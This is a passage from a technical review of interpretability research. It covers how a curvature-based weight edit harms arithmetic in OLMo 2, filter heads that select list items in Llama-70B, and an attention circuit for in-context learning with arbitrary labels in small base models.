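On TriviaQA, the curvature edit lowered the score by 13.2 points without a passage and 4.0 with one. Jin and colleagues also found a larger drop without a passage when they used ordinary pruning. BalancedSubnet had the opposite effect, lowering the score by 1.4 points without a passage and 5.2 with one, so not all damage to the model causes a larger drop without a passage.

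In Merullo and colleagues' comparison of task groups, the edited model kept 74–86% of its original score on closed-book questions and 66–74% on mathematics, but 93–99% on open-book questions and 95–106% on logical reasoning. It lost more accuracy on rarer kinds of fact. Its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original, while its accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. The averaging argument predicts this, since the model uses the weights behind a rare fact on fewer texts.

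The evidence that logic is preserved is weaker than the evidence that factual recall and arithmetic get worse. Each BIG-Bench Hard task in the table has about 250 questions, so the gain on Boolean expressions is 12 questions and could easily be chance, while the loss on multistep arithmetic is 44 questions. The tasks that involve tracking three, five or seven shuffled objects couldn't have shown a loss, because the original model scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2% on them, about what guessing would score. Web of Lies and logical deduction are more informative, because the original model was well above chance on both.

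### Where the calculations went wrong

Merullo and colleagues compared the written solutions of the original and edited models to find the source of the errors. In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. Both models worked out these numbers with identical reasoning and set up the same final addition, but the edited model added incorrectly and got 220 instead of 260.

Scores by subject fit this example. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, mathematics accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science accuracy barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.3%. Most questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and the edit removed more than half of the mathematics accuracy above that level.

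Small losses in accuracy also compound over the steps of a word problem. If a problem needs three calculations and the edited model keeps 87% of its accuracy on each, it keeps only 66% of its score. Compounding can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell by at least a quarter on SimpleMath, a set of single two-digit additions and subtractions.

Merullo and colleagues' example of improved logic is less convincing. The task was to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". Both models wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The original model then joined this result to the last "False" with "or" and answered "True". The edited model used "and" and answered "False", which is correct despite the error in its reasoning.

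### Stored sums, narrow machinery or lost precision

One explanation for the drop is that the model had stored many of the sums. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and training data may contain a large share of them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested Olmo 3, a later model in the same family, on four- and six-digit sums. Few of these sums appeared in exactly the same form in the model's public post-training data, so it is less likely to have relied on stored answers for them. They could still have appeared in its earlier training on general text.

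*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models calculate more accurately with numbers that are common in their training data. A model that had memorised sums would show this pattern, but so would a model that used a general method and had learnt poor representations of rare numbers.

Alternatively, the model may really calculate, but with parts that it uses for few other texts. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* suggests something similar, that a learnt rule for sums like 30 + 60 may use parts of the model that also support memorised text.

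Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found mechanisms of this kind in four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B. They traced arithmetic to about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Several such neurons together favour 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

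Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a robust algorithm and a table of memorised sums. A neuron that helps only with answers from 150 to 180 affects predictions in very few texts, so its weights could easily have low average curvature.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a more unified mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, in which just 28 neurons in one layer help to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Different groups of neurons represent the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

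Zeroing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in that layer's feed-forward part reduced it only to 86%. Because addition relies heavily on so few neurons, and several kinds of question share them, the model probably doesn't store a separate answer for each sum.

If OLMo 2 used a similar shared mechanism, removing the weights should also have made its answers about dates less accurate. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard's date questions fell only from 62.8% to 59.6%, but choosing among listed dates may require little addition.

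Lost precision could also explain the drop. A sum has only one right answer, so a disturbance too small to spoil a sentence could still turn 260 into 250. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just the two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, probability shifted from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

The comparison with BalancedSubnet counts against the simplest version of this explanation. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but reduced multistep arithmetic by only 2 points, compared with 17.6 for the curvature edit. Object counting, however, fell sharply under both methods. BalancedSubnet is also an imperfect control because it concentrates its damage on memorised text. A better control would remove random components from the same three layers until perplexity rose by the same amount.

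### When low curvature is not memory

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment on networks small enough to avoid the K-FAC approximation. They trained an image classifier that also had to memorise 500 images of random noise. Keeping only the 45 or so most sharply curved directions in the first layer preserved nearly all its accuracy on real images but less than 30% on the noise. In the last layer, accuracy on real images and noise rose together as they restored directions, so the method couldn't separate the two.

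They also trained small transformers to infer linear functions from examples in the prompt. The models first learned to handle new functions, then got worse at it as they memorised the functions in the training set. Removing low-curvature directions from a feed-forward part recovered about half of the lost ability, but doing the same to an attention layer only made the model worse.

A linear model that Bernstein and colleagues could analyse exactly shows how the method can remove something useful. Suppose that the noise features have a variance of 1, and let d be their number and n − r the effective number of training examples. A useful feature becomes mixed with the noise if its variance is below

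1 + √(d/(n − r))

With 100 noise features and 400 effective examples, for instance, the threshold is 1.5. Removing the flattest directions then removes some of the useful feature along with the memorised noise. Addition could be such a feature in a language model. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions may contain precise and sophisticated structure.

### Sums the model has not seen

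Marking arithmetic with a program ensures that the marks are correct, but not that the model reached its answers by a general method. As with lists, the model is less likely to have stored the answers when the inputs are larger. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, for example.

Held-out sums would test the stored-sum explanation directly. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) describes small language models trained from scratch on data that excluded 985 two-digit problems, including both orders of each pair. The models solved these problems almost perfectly when they followed other text, as problems had in training, but not reliably when they came at the start. If the curvature edit harmed these unseen sums as much as the trained ones, the loss of memorized sums couldn't be the cause.

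OLMo 2's training data is public, so researchers could count how often each sum appears in it. If the model stores sums as it stores facts, the most common ones should survive the edit best. Researchers could also add some sums to the text used to estimate curvature, then test the edited model on other sums. If the model uses the same weights for different sums, this would raise the average curvature of those weights, so the edit should spare them and the other sums should survive too. If it stores each sum separately, only the added sums would be protected.

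Lost precision should produce many near misses, so the errors could help to identify it. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) analysed errors in sums of up to 100 digits. In Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, 87.9% of errors fitted the pattern of either misaligning the two numbers or mishandling a carry when a column added up to 9 or 10. Misaligned numbers look like slips in column addition, but confusing 9 with 10 could also come from an imprecise representation of the column's total.

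Finding carries inside a model doesn't settle the question either. Dalton could read them from Olmo 3's internal values, but patching in values from a problem with the opposite carry didn't produce the predicted answer in any of 64 test pairs. The model may not use that information to add, or it may use it somewhere the patch didn't change.

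## Finding an item in a list: filter heads in Llama-70B

Activation patching has given clearer results on a simpler task, in which a model picks an item out of a list by its category. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied this task mainly in Llama-70B, a pretrained and instruction-tuned model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. The model meets the task only in prompts like this one:

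```
Options: Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone
Find the vehicle in this list.
Answer:
```

The prompt states the rule in words and contains no demonstrations, so the model has to apply the rule but not infer it. A program draws the items from a table of categories and puts the category into the question. Each item in a list begins with a different token, so the first token of the answer shows which item the model chose. Llama-70B chose correctly on 99.3% of 1,024 prompts.

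### From the list to the answer

Sen Sharma and colleagues divide the computation into three steps, named after the "map", "filter" and "reduce" functions that programmers use on lists. In the map step, the model adds information it has learned about each item to the running vector at that item's position. For example, the vector at "Peach" comes to encode that a peach is a fruit. Earlier studies of fact recall had described this step.

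The filter step happens at the end of the prompt, at the colon after "Answer". There, certain heads in the middle layers form a query vector that represents the test "is this a vehicle?". This query matches the keys of items that pass the test, so the heads attend mostly to "Scooter". Sen Sharma and colleagues call these heads "filter heads".

In the reduce step, later layers turn the selection into the kind of answer the question requires, such as the item's name or its letter in a multiple-choice list. The filter heads seem to pass on both the item and its position. When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the heads' outputs between prompts that listed the same items in different orders, the scores rose for both the original answer and the item now in its old position. They consider this result inconclusive, because filter heads in earlier layers may also pass the test itself to filter heads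 in later layers.

### Moving a test between prompts

The main experiment uses two prompts with different lists and different tests. Suppose the task in the source prompt is to find the fruit among a cherry, a knife, a pen and an ambulance, and the destination prompt is the one above, where the task is to find a vehicle. The lists share no items, but the destination list must contain something that passes the source prompt's test, here the peach. The experimenter saves a head's query vector at the final token of the source prompt and patches it into the same head at the end of the destination prompt.

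If the saved vector represents "is this a fruit?", the head should now attend to the peach instead of the scooter. Head 19 in layer 35 does this. Only the query vector has changed, so the head is applying the source prompt's test to a list that wasn't in that prompt.

The vector might instead represent the cherry, and match the peach only because the model represents the two fruits similarly. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source prompts that asked for a category with no members in the list. Patching still made the model choose the intended item in 410 of 512 cases (80%), so the vector doesn't depend on the source list containing an answer.

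They also tested the keys by patching in the query vector for "fruit" and then swapping the keys of the peach and an unrelated item, such as the watch. The heads then attended to the unrelated item, and the model preferred it in 78% of cases. The query vector therefore carries the test, which is applied to properties carried by the keys. Tests can also be combined. When they added the vectors for "fruit" and "vehicle" and inserted the sum into a third prompt, the model chose the only item that was a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

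### Selecting the heads and scoring them

Patching one head is often too weak to change the model's answer, because the other filter heads still apply the original test. Head 19 in layer 35 had the largest effect and raised the target's logit by 3.5. The next largest effect was 1.4, and most of the heads that were eventually selected had an effect below 0.1. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for a group of heads to patch together. They gave each head a switch, m, and set its query vector at the final token to

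q = m · q_source + (1 − m) · q_destination

A head with m = 1 receives the source's vector and a head with m = 0 keeps its own. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the switches on 1,024 examples to minimise

−logit(target) + average logit of the other items + λ · (number of heads switched on)

The last term keeps the group small. With λ = 0.02, the value that gave the best results, the search selected 79 heads, 1.5% of the total. Choosing 79 heads either by where they attended or by their individual effects worked less well.

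The causality score measures how often the patched group succeeds:

causality = (pairs in which the target gets the highest score of any item in the destination list) / (all pairs)

The test uses 512 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly without patching. A patch with no effect leaves the original answer in place, so it scores 0 rather than the 0.2 expected from guessing. Patching 79 random heads scored 0.00. The standard error of a score near 0.86 is about 1.5 percentage points.

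Sen Sharma and colleagues raise the scores in two ways. They patch both the word "Answer" and the colon after it, because the model may begin to apply the test before it reaches the colon. They also average the saved query vector over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions, which raised the scores by 7 to 10 points. Without averaging, the patched model sometimes chose the item in the same position as the source's answer, so the vector carried some information about position as well as the test.

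### Categories, nationalities and rhymes

The search chose these 79 heads for their effect on object categories, so a high score on object categories is unsurprising. Their scores on other kinds of test are more informative. The table also gives results for Google's Gemma-27B, on which Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the search.

| What the question asks for | Causality in Llama-70B | Causality in Gemma-27B |
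|---|---|---|
| An object of a given category | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| A person with a given profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| A landmark in a given country | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| A person of a given nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| A word that rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 |

Finding an actor thus relies on almost the same heads as finding a fruit. The heads also work on longer lists, with a score close to 0.8 when the destination list had seven wrong items. The form of the prompt made little difference. In Gemma-27B, moving the test between lists on one line and bulleted lists gave scores of 0.80 to 0.83, and moving it between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai gave 0.76 to 0.85. Llama-70B was similarly robust.

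Llama-70B answers 99.2% of the nationality questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low score. The information may arrive too late for the filter heads, because the model reads each name before it sees the question and may not add the person's nationality to the running vector there. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried putting "Recall the nationality of these people:" before the list. The score rose from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar line raised the score for landmarks from 0.576 to 0.670. These lines name a property but not the country in the question, so the model couldn't have used them to pick out the answer in advance. Both scores still remained well below 0.86. Other heads, which the search on object categories had no reason to select, may do part of the filtering.

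Llama-70B can find rhymes, since the score includes only prompts that it answers correctly, but it must do so in some way that these heads don't control. The heads also didn't single out the right item in examples that required counting letters or putting words in alphabetical order. They seem to apply many kinds of test, all based on meaning.

Testing items by meaning requires facts stored in the weights, since the prompt doesn't state, for example, that a peach is a fruit. A model can decide whether a list contains a 7 just by comparing tokens in the prompt, as in the item-detection tasks described earlier. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) describes attention heads in GPT-2 and a small Pythia model that do something similar: they test whether the current token has already appeared in the text. To find the fruit, a model must recall facts in the map step and apply a general procedure in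 the filter step. A pruned model might therefore fail because it has lost facts about fruit, even if its filter heads are intact. An experimenter could test the filter step separately by inventing names for the items and stating each one's category in the prompt.

### Selecting, counting and answering yes or no

Sen Sharma and colleagues used six tasks that begin with the same kind of test but need different answers. They searched for a separate group of heads for each task. They then ablated each group by letting its heads attend from the final token only to a marker at the start of the text. The last two columns show accuracy on 512 prompts that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy without ablation would be 100%.

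| Task | Accuracy of the intact model on all prompts | Heads selected | After ablating them | After ablating random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 99.3% | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter | 98.6% | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 78.4% | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 87.0% | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 67.4% | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
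| Is there a match? | 91.0% | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The heads are necessary for the four selection tasks. With them ablated, the model named the matching item 22.5% of the time, little better than the 20% expected from choosing at random among five items. Its 0.4% accuracy on the lettered lists is far below chance, so it may often have failed to give a letter at all. These experiments don't test whether the heads are sufficient, because the rest of the network was always running.

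The selection tasks also share many of their heads. A group of heads selected for one task usually scored at least 0.70 on the others, although the group for lettered lists did worse. But query vectors saved from "name the first match" or "name the last match" worked within their own task and poorly in others, probably because they mix the category with the instruction about which match to choose.

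Counting is an exception. Heads chosen for the selection tasks failed to control counting, though heads chosen for counting partly controlled selection. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that counting shares some components with selection but needs others, which they haven't found. One reason to expect this is that attention weights sum to 1, so a head that divides its attention equally among the vehicles returns the average of their values. That average alone isn't enough to tell whether there were two vehicles or four.

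Of the six tasks, the yes-or-no question is the closest to item detection, but the method explains it least. Even the heads selected for this task had a poor causality score on it. The model can still do the task with those 21 heads ablated, but this doesn't show that it can do the task without filtering, because the search failed to find heads that controlled the answer. How Llama-70B decides that a list contains a kitchen appliance therefore remains unknown.

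Sen Sharma and colleagues compared their 79 filter heads with equal numbers of function-vector heads and induction heads, and with the concept-copying heads that Feucht and colleagues had found. The causality score was 0.002 for function-vector heads, 0.080 for concept-copying heads and 0.00 for induction heads. This comparison favours filter heads, because the search selected them for the effect of changing their query vectors, whereas function-vector heads are defined by their outputs. Ablation is a fairer comparison. Accuracy was 22.5% after ablating the filter heads, 88.3% after ablating the function-vector heads and 98.2% after ablating the concept-copying heads. Function-vector heads mattered much more in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, where the model had to infer the task from demonstrations instead of reading it in the question.

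### When the question comes first

Moving the question in front of the list leaves Llama-70B's accuracy unchanged at 99.3%, but the causality score falls almost to zero, so the model evidently reaches the same answers in another way. In Gemma-27B, the causality score falls from 0.824 to 0.055.

Attention only carries information forward, so if the question follows the list, the vector at an item such as "Peach" can't contain anything about the question, and the model has to test the items after it reads the question. If the question comes first, the model can test each item as it reads it and store the result in the vector at that position. At the end it only has to find the item marked as a match. Programmers call the first strategy lazy evaluation and the second eager evaluation.

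Sen Sharma and colleagues first tested this explanation by replacing the running vectors at each item with vectors saved from a neutral text that contained the same word but no question. This kept the word's meaning but erased any mark of whether the item matched. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first, but only to 96.1% when it came last.

Sen Sharma and colleagues then moved the mark to a different item. In their example, the list is watch, peach, truck, monkey, knife, and the question asks for the vehicle. They replaced the vectors at "Monkey" with ones saved from a prompt that asked for an animal, and the vectors at every other item with ones from a prompt whose question didn't match that item, so only "Monkey" carried a mark. At the same time, they replaced the vectors at the last two tokens with ones from a prompt that asked for the fruit, one layer at a time.

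Inserting these vectors in an early layer made the model choose the monkey, although neither question had asked for an animal. In late layers, the inserted vectors already contained the answer to the fruit question, and the model gave that answer. Moving the mark had almost no effect when the question came last. Together with the erasure experiment, this is strong evidence that the model marks items early when it can.

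The early marks don't completely replace the filter heads. Without the marks, accuracy is 46.1%, still about twice what guessing among five items would give. In Gemma-27B, query vectors from prompts with the question last could also redirect the answer in prompts with the question first, with a score of 0.412. The reverse transfer scored 0.190. Both methods therefore seem to operate at once, and the position of the question determines which has more influence on the answer.

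### One task, more than one mechanism

A claim about the mechanism for a task has to specify the form of the prompt. An experimenter who always put the question last would conclude that Llama-70B finds fruit with filter heads, but one who always put it first would find the early marks and might overlook the heads. Small networks trained to sort can also reach the same score with different algorithms, but Llama-70B contains both methods in a single trained model.

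Order does affect accuracy in some other tasks. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models scored over 14 points higher when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after. The paper attributes this to the same one-way attention, which prevents the options from drawing on a passage that follows them.

Other changes of wording can also matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) traced separate circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence, and found that a circuit from one variant often failed to account for the model's behaviour on another. In some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other's variant, which is hard to explain if both variants use one mechanism. By contrast, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain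 Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that prompts with instructions and prompts with examples relied on shared components when the task was the same, such as naming the company that makes a product.

A model can also combine mechanisms within one prompt. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how models retrieve one of several linked items, such as the box that contains a hat. The models used both the item's position and the identities of the items, and position became less reliable for items in the middle as the number of items grew. The traces of position in the filter heads' query vectors are consistent with this finding.

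Sen Sharma and colleagues also found filter heads in Llama-8B and Gemma-9B, with scores of 0.826 and 0.856 for object categories. Transfer between tasks was somewhat weaker in these smaller models. Finding the heads in two model families makes it less likely that they are peculiar to Llama-70B, but the team used similar prompt templates in all the experiments and examined the same few tokens at the end of the prompt.

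Later work from the same laboratory suggests that the last restriction matters. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images and text. They showed it a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape. As in Llama-70B, the query vectors encoded the request and the key vectors encoded the contents of the panels. Patching the queries of eight heads transferred the request in 81.0% of cases, and patching the keys that eight heads read transferred the layout in 83.1%.

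However, the model made the match at the word for the shape, such as "star", and not at the end of the prompt. Other heads then carried the location of the matching panel to the token where the answer begins. If Llama-70B sometimes does the same, patching its last two tokens would miss the match. In a question about who comes from China, for example, the model might already identify the person at the word "China". That could explain part of the low score on nationality, and patching the query vectors at "China" would test this explanation.

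## Labelling sentences with invented words: a circuit in three pretrained models

The filter heads in Llama-70B apply a test that the question states in words. When a prompt contains only solved examples, the model has to get the rule from them. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three pretrained models do this with sentences and arbitrary labels, as in this prompt:

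```
The soup was cold -> bar
We danced until midnight -> foo
The train broke down again -> bar
What a lovely garden -> foo
The room smelled of damp ->
```

The correct answer is "bar", the label that follows the complaints. The models are Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have three to four billion weights each. All three are base models (not instruction-tuned), and the task appears only in their prompts.

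### What the labels rule out

Arbitrary labels control for memorized associations. A model that had stored a link between complaints and "bar" would answer this prompt correctly, but it would fail if "foo" and "bar" were swapped throughout. To get both versions right, it has to use the pairings in the prompt. Some prompts use nonsense for the sentences too, such as "kludom trolom blidom", where the label depends on the words' endings.

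The control covers only the link between class and label, because the models had already learnt in training to tell complaints from compliments. The labels also show the models which answers are available, whatever inputs they are paired with. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave models descriptions of animals labelled with a random mixture of five nonsense words, then a description of a dog. Four models put 42–67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

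Picking the right label from the available ones is harder. In OPT-1.3B, *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) found that patching late feed-forward layers changed the kind of answer, from sports to foods, in every trial. Patching in a particular pairing, such as Tim with basketball instead of tennis, changed the answer only 62% of the time. Gao and Gao therefore compared only the probabilities of the two labels:

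margin = ln P(correct label) − ln P(other label)

The margin is measured in nats. A margin of 0 means that the two labels are equally likely, 0.7 means that the correct label is about twice as likely as the other, and 2 means that it is about seven times as likely.

### A memory slot at each label

Gao and Gao describe each label position as a slot in a key-value memory. The running vector there stores the label, such as "bar", and the class of the sentence before it, such as "complaint". Attention heads find the slot using the class as the key, then copy the label, which is the value.

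In the example, about twenty heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the position of its label. At the final arrow, other heads classify "The room smelled of damp" as a complaint. About ninety heads in the upper layers, the readers, match this class against the stored ones and copy the labels from the matching positions, both of which contain "bar". They resemble induction heads, but they match a class instead of a repeated token. An early signal that some label has repeated also makes the readers attend to the label positions, and about two dozen heads make the most recent label, here "foo", less likely.

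To test this account, Gao and Gao patched activations between pairs of prompts that were identical token for token except in one span. The table shows how much each change to the prompt moved the original answer's margin.

| Change to the prompt | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | −7.18 | −5.55 | −4.92 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
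| Replace one sentence with another of the same class | +0.08 | – | – |

The change of −7.18 nats moved the margin from about +3.6 to about −3.6, so Qwen reversed its answer when the labels changed places. The same-class control has a 95% interval of −0.07 to +0.23, so replacing a complaint with another complaint made no detectable difference. Changing a sentence's class had a far smaller effect in SmolLM3 and Llama than in Qwen, though the number of prompts also differed (432 for those two models, 176 for Qwen). In a later test with rare words as labels, the effects were similar in all three models, at −1.80 to −2.05 nats.

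Patching the keys and values at the label positions in every layer reproduced the label exchange exactly. The two prompts differ only at those positions, so this would happen even in an untrained transformer and is not evidence for the circuit. Narrower patches are informative. In Qwen, the values at the label positions in layers 21–29 accounted for 86% of the effect.

The eight reader heads with the sharpest attention store the class mostly in their keys and the label mostly in their values. When the labels changed places, patching the values moved the margin by −2.16 nats, while patching the keys moved it by 0.56 nats in the wrong direction. When a sentence changed class, patching the keys moved the margin by −0.55 nats and patching the values moved it by only +0.10. This is good evidence that the heads use the class to find a slot and then copy the label from it.

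### A formula for the readers' attention

Because attention weights sum to 1, the share that a reader gives to the matching slots should follow a simple formula:

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

Here n is the number of matching slots and N is the total number of slots. L is the difference between a matching slot's attention score and a non-matching slot's, and c is the combined pull of the rest of the prompt. For example, with L = 2 and c = 30, a reader gives 55% of its attention to the matching slots when six of the twelve slots match.

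Gao and Gao fitted these constants for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations and between two and six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. That tolerance is generous, since some of these heads gave only 0.03 of their attention to the slots, and even a prediction of zero would have been within 0.1. The fit also has two adjustable constants for only four values of n.

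Predicting results on a different set of prompts is a harder test. With the same constants and one demonstration per class, the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. With eighteen demonstrations, it rose to 0.15 and 0.13, missing Gao and Gao's target of less than 0.07. In the example above, the formula predicts that going from six matching slots out of twelve to nine out of eighteen raises the share from 55% to 63%. In one real head, the share rose only from 18% to 19%. Each head seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching slots, even when there are more of them, and the formula doesn't explain why.

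### The signal that a label has repeated

A reader head's attention has to go somewhere even when the prompt contains nothing useful to copy, and in these heads it goes mostly to the first token. Gao and Gao found that a signal at the final arrow shifts this attention to the label slots.

The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. More demonstrations could help for many reasons, so a further comparison used only prompts with four demonstrations. In some, two labels each appeared twice, and in the others, four labels each appeared once. One direction in Qwen's running vector separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, averaging about +18 when labels repeated and −21 when they didn't. Ablating sixteen early heads that detect repeated tokens lowered the +18 average to −0.3, while ablating sixteen random heads changed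 it by at most 0.7.

In three strong readers, adding this direction to prompts without repeated labels lowered the first token's attention score relative to the matching slots by 1.75 to 3.65 nats. Random directions changed it by at most 0.2 nats. How this signal affects the answer is less certain. Only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on Qwen's margin passed through the query vectors of the twenty readers tested. In SmolLM3, ablating the repeat detectors raised the margin by 0.90 nats, although the account predicts a fall. Gao and Gao consider the detectors' effect on behaviour established only in Qwen.

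To find out why a model would develop such a signal, they trained small transformers with 3.4 million weights on an artificial version of the task. When copying a label was always the right strategy, no repeat signal appeared in any of six runs. They then made the answers unpredictable whenever no label had repeated, and the signal appeared in all four runs that learnt the task. Adding or removing it, however, affected the answers only partly. Ordinary text might favour the signal for a similar reason, since most words that follow an arrow are not labels to copy.

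### Readers and the heads that oppose them

No single head is essential. Ablating any one head in Qwen changed the margin by at most 0.14 nats. Ablating twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Ablating the 24 heads that push against the latest label raised the margin by 1.39 nats, from 0.68 to about 2.07, compared with a rise of 0.22 for random heads. In Llama, with twelve demonstrations, ablating the readers lowered the margin by 0.56 nats and ablating the opposing heads raised it by 1.90, compared with changes of 0.00 and +0.12 for random heads.

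The opposing heads correct a bias in the readers, which attend more to later slots. Without the opposing heads, Qwen tends to predict whichever label came last. The correction is imperfect, since reordering the demonstrations in the intact model still moved the margin by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, had proposed that values carry the labels while queries and keys match the sentences, and had linked the bias towards recent labels to this matching. They reported that zeroing 1% of the heads in Llama-7B and GPT-J reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. But these averages cover only the cases in which the correct label was the one the zeroed heads promoted. When they zeroed Llama's "foo" heads, accuracy fell to almost zero where "foo" was correct and rose to 99.2% where "bar" was correct. The model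 had mostly stopped answering "foo", which is different from losing the ability to match sentences.

Gao and Gao avoid this problem by patching information about the class. They changed a sentence's class and patched only the outputs of twenty readers at the final arrow. In Qwen, this reproduced 60% of the change in the margin with rare words as labels and 57% with symbols such as "foo". It reproduced 45–54% in Llama and slightly more than the whole change in SmolLM3, where other heads presumably pushed the margin the other way. Patching sixteen random heads in Llama and SmolLM3 moved the margin by at most 0.16 nats.

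There are so many readers partly because each has a weak effect. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Ablating seventeen readers lowered Qwen's margin on rare-word labels by 0.89 nats, and multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of the loss, so the seventeen must also supply something that the other three lack.

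The named heads are enough to choose a label but don't reproduce the model's confidence. Gao and Gao kept 79 heads at the final arrow, along with the late feed-forward parts, and replaced the outputs of the other heads there with outputs from another prompt. On symbol labels, Qwen's margin fell from 0.55 to 0.27. It fell to −0.10 when they kept a random set of similar size instead. When they expanded the set to 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads, the margin rose to 1.44, more than twice the original, because many of the omitted heads normally reduce it. The label positions ran normally, so the experiment tests whether the heads are sufficient to read the slots but doesn't test whether they are sufficient to fill them.

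### Meaningful labels in models of four sizes

When the labels are ordinary words instead of invented ones, a model can draw on what it remembers from training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that small models ignored flipped labels, such as "positive" after hostile reviews, while large ones could follow them. Gao and Gao looked for the cause of this difference in Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, repeating the search for attention heads in each.

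| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with symbol labels | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| Margin with ordinary word labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with those words flipped | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| Number of readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Total effect of heads that hold back word meaning | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

Half the sum of the ordinary and flipped margins measures how strongly the model follows the demonstrations, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the words' meanings. In the model with 0.6 billion weights, both are about 1.1 nats, so they cancel when the labels are flipped. In the model with 8 billion, the demonstrations contribute 3.9 nats and the meanings 2.85.

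Opposing heads, readers and the repeat signal were present at every size, so the ability to follow flipped labels doesn't seem to need a new component. Gao and Gao point out that the heads holding back word meaning grew stronger as the flipped-label margin grew. With four models from one family, this is weak evidence of cause, since many things increase with model size. The last row also adds up the effects of removing heads one at a time, and this sum can differ greatly from the effect of removing them together.

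### What the model must already recognise

The circuit can only look up a class that the model has already computed. Gao and Gao found that the models never learnt labels that depended on whether a count was odd or even, on a word's third letter or on rules about digits, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. None of these properties was available in a simple linear form at the final arrow. When they wrote a usable class signal into the slots and the query by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the reading mechanism worked at least partly once it had a class to match.

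Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, reached a similar conclusion by training a GPT-2 model from scratch. The task combined a linear rule with arbitrary labels that the model had to find in the prompt. After training on many different labels, the model could use labels it had never seen, but it failed when the researchers replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, even though the right label was in the prompt. In Pan and colleagues' terms, success with abstract labels is task learning, but here it depended on the model having learnt a suitable rule in training.

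Wang and colleagues also tested the pretrained Llama-3-8B on random linear rules that sorted word vectors into ten classes. It scored close to 10%, the chance level, but did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the word and repeat its label. A GPT-2 model trained on the linear task could do it. However, a rule over whole word vectors is much harder to infer than Jin and colleagues' four-number classifiers, so Llama's failure may reflect the task's difficulty as well as its unfamiliarity.

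Gao and Gao found no step resembling rule-fitting or gradient descent, and conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval. They tested short sentences and mostly two classes, with up to twelve demonstrations in the main tests. Inferring a numerical rule might require a different mechanism.

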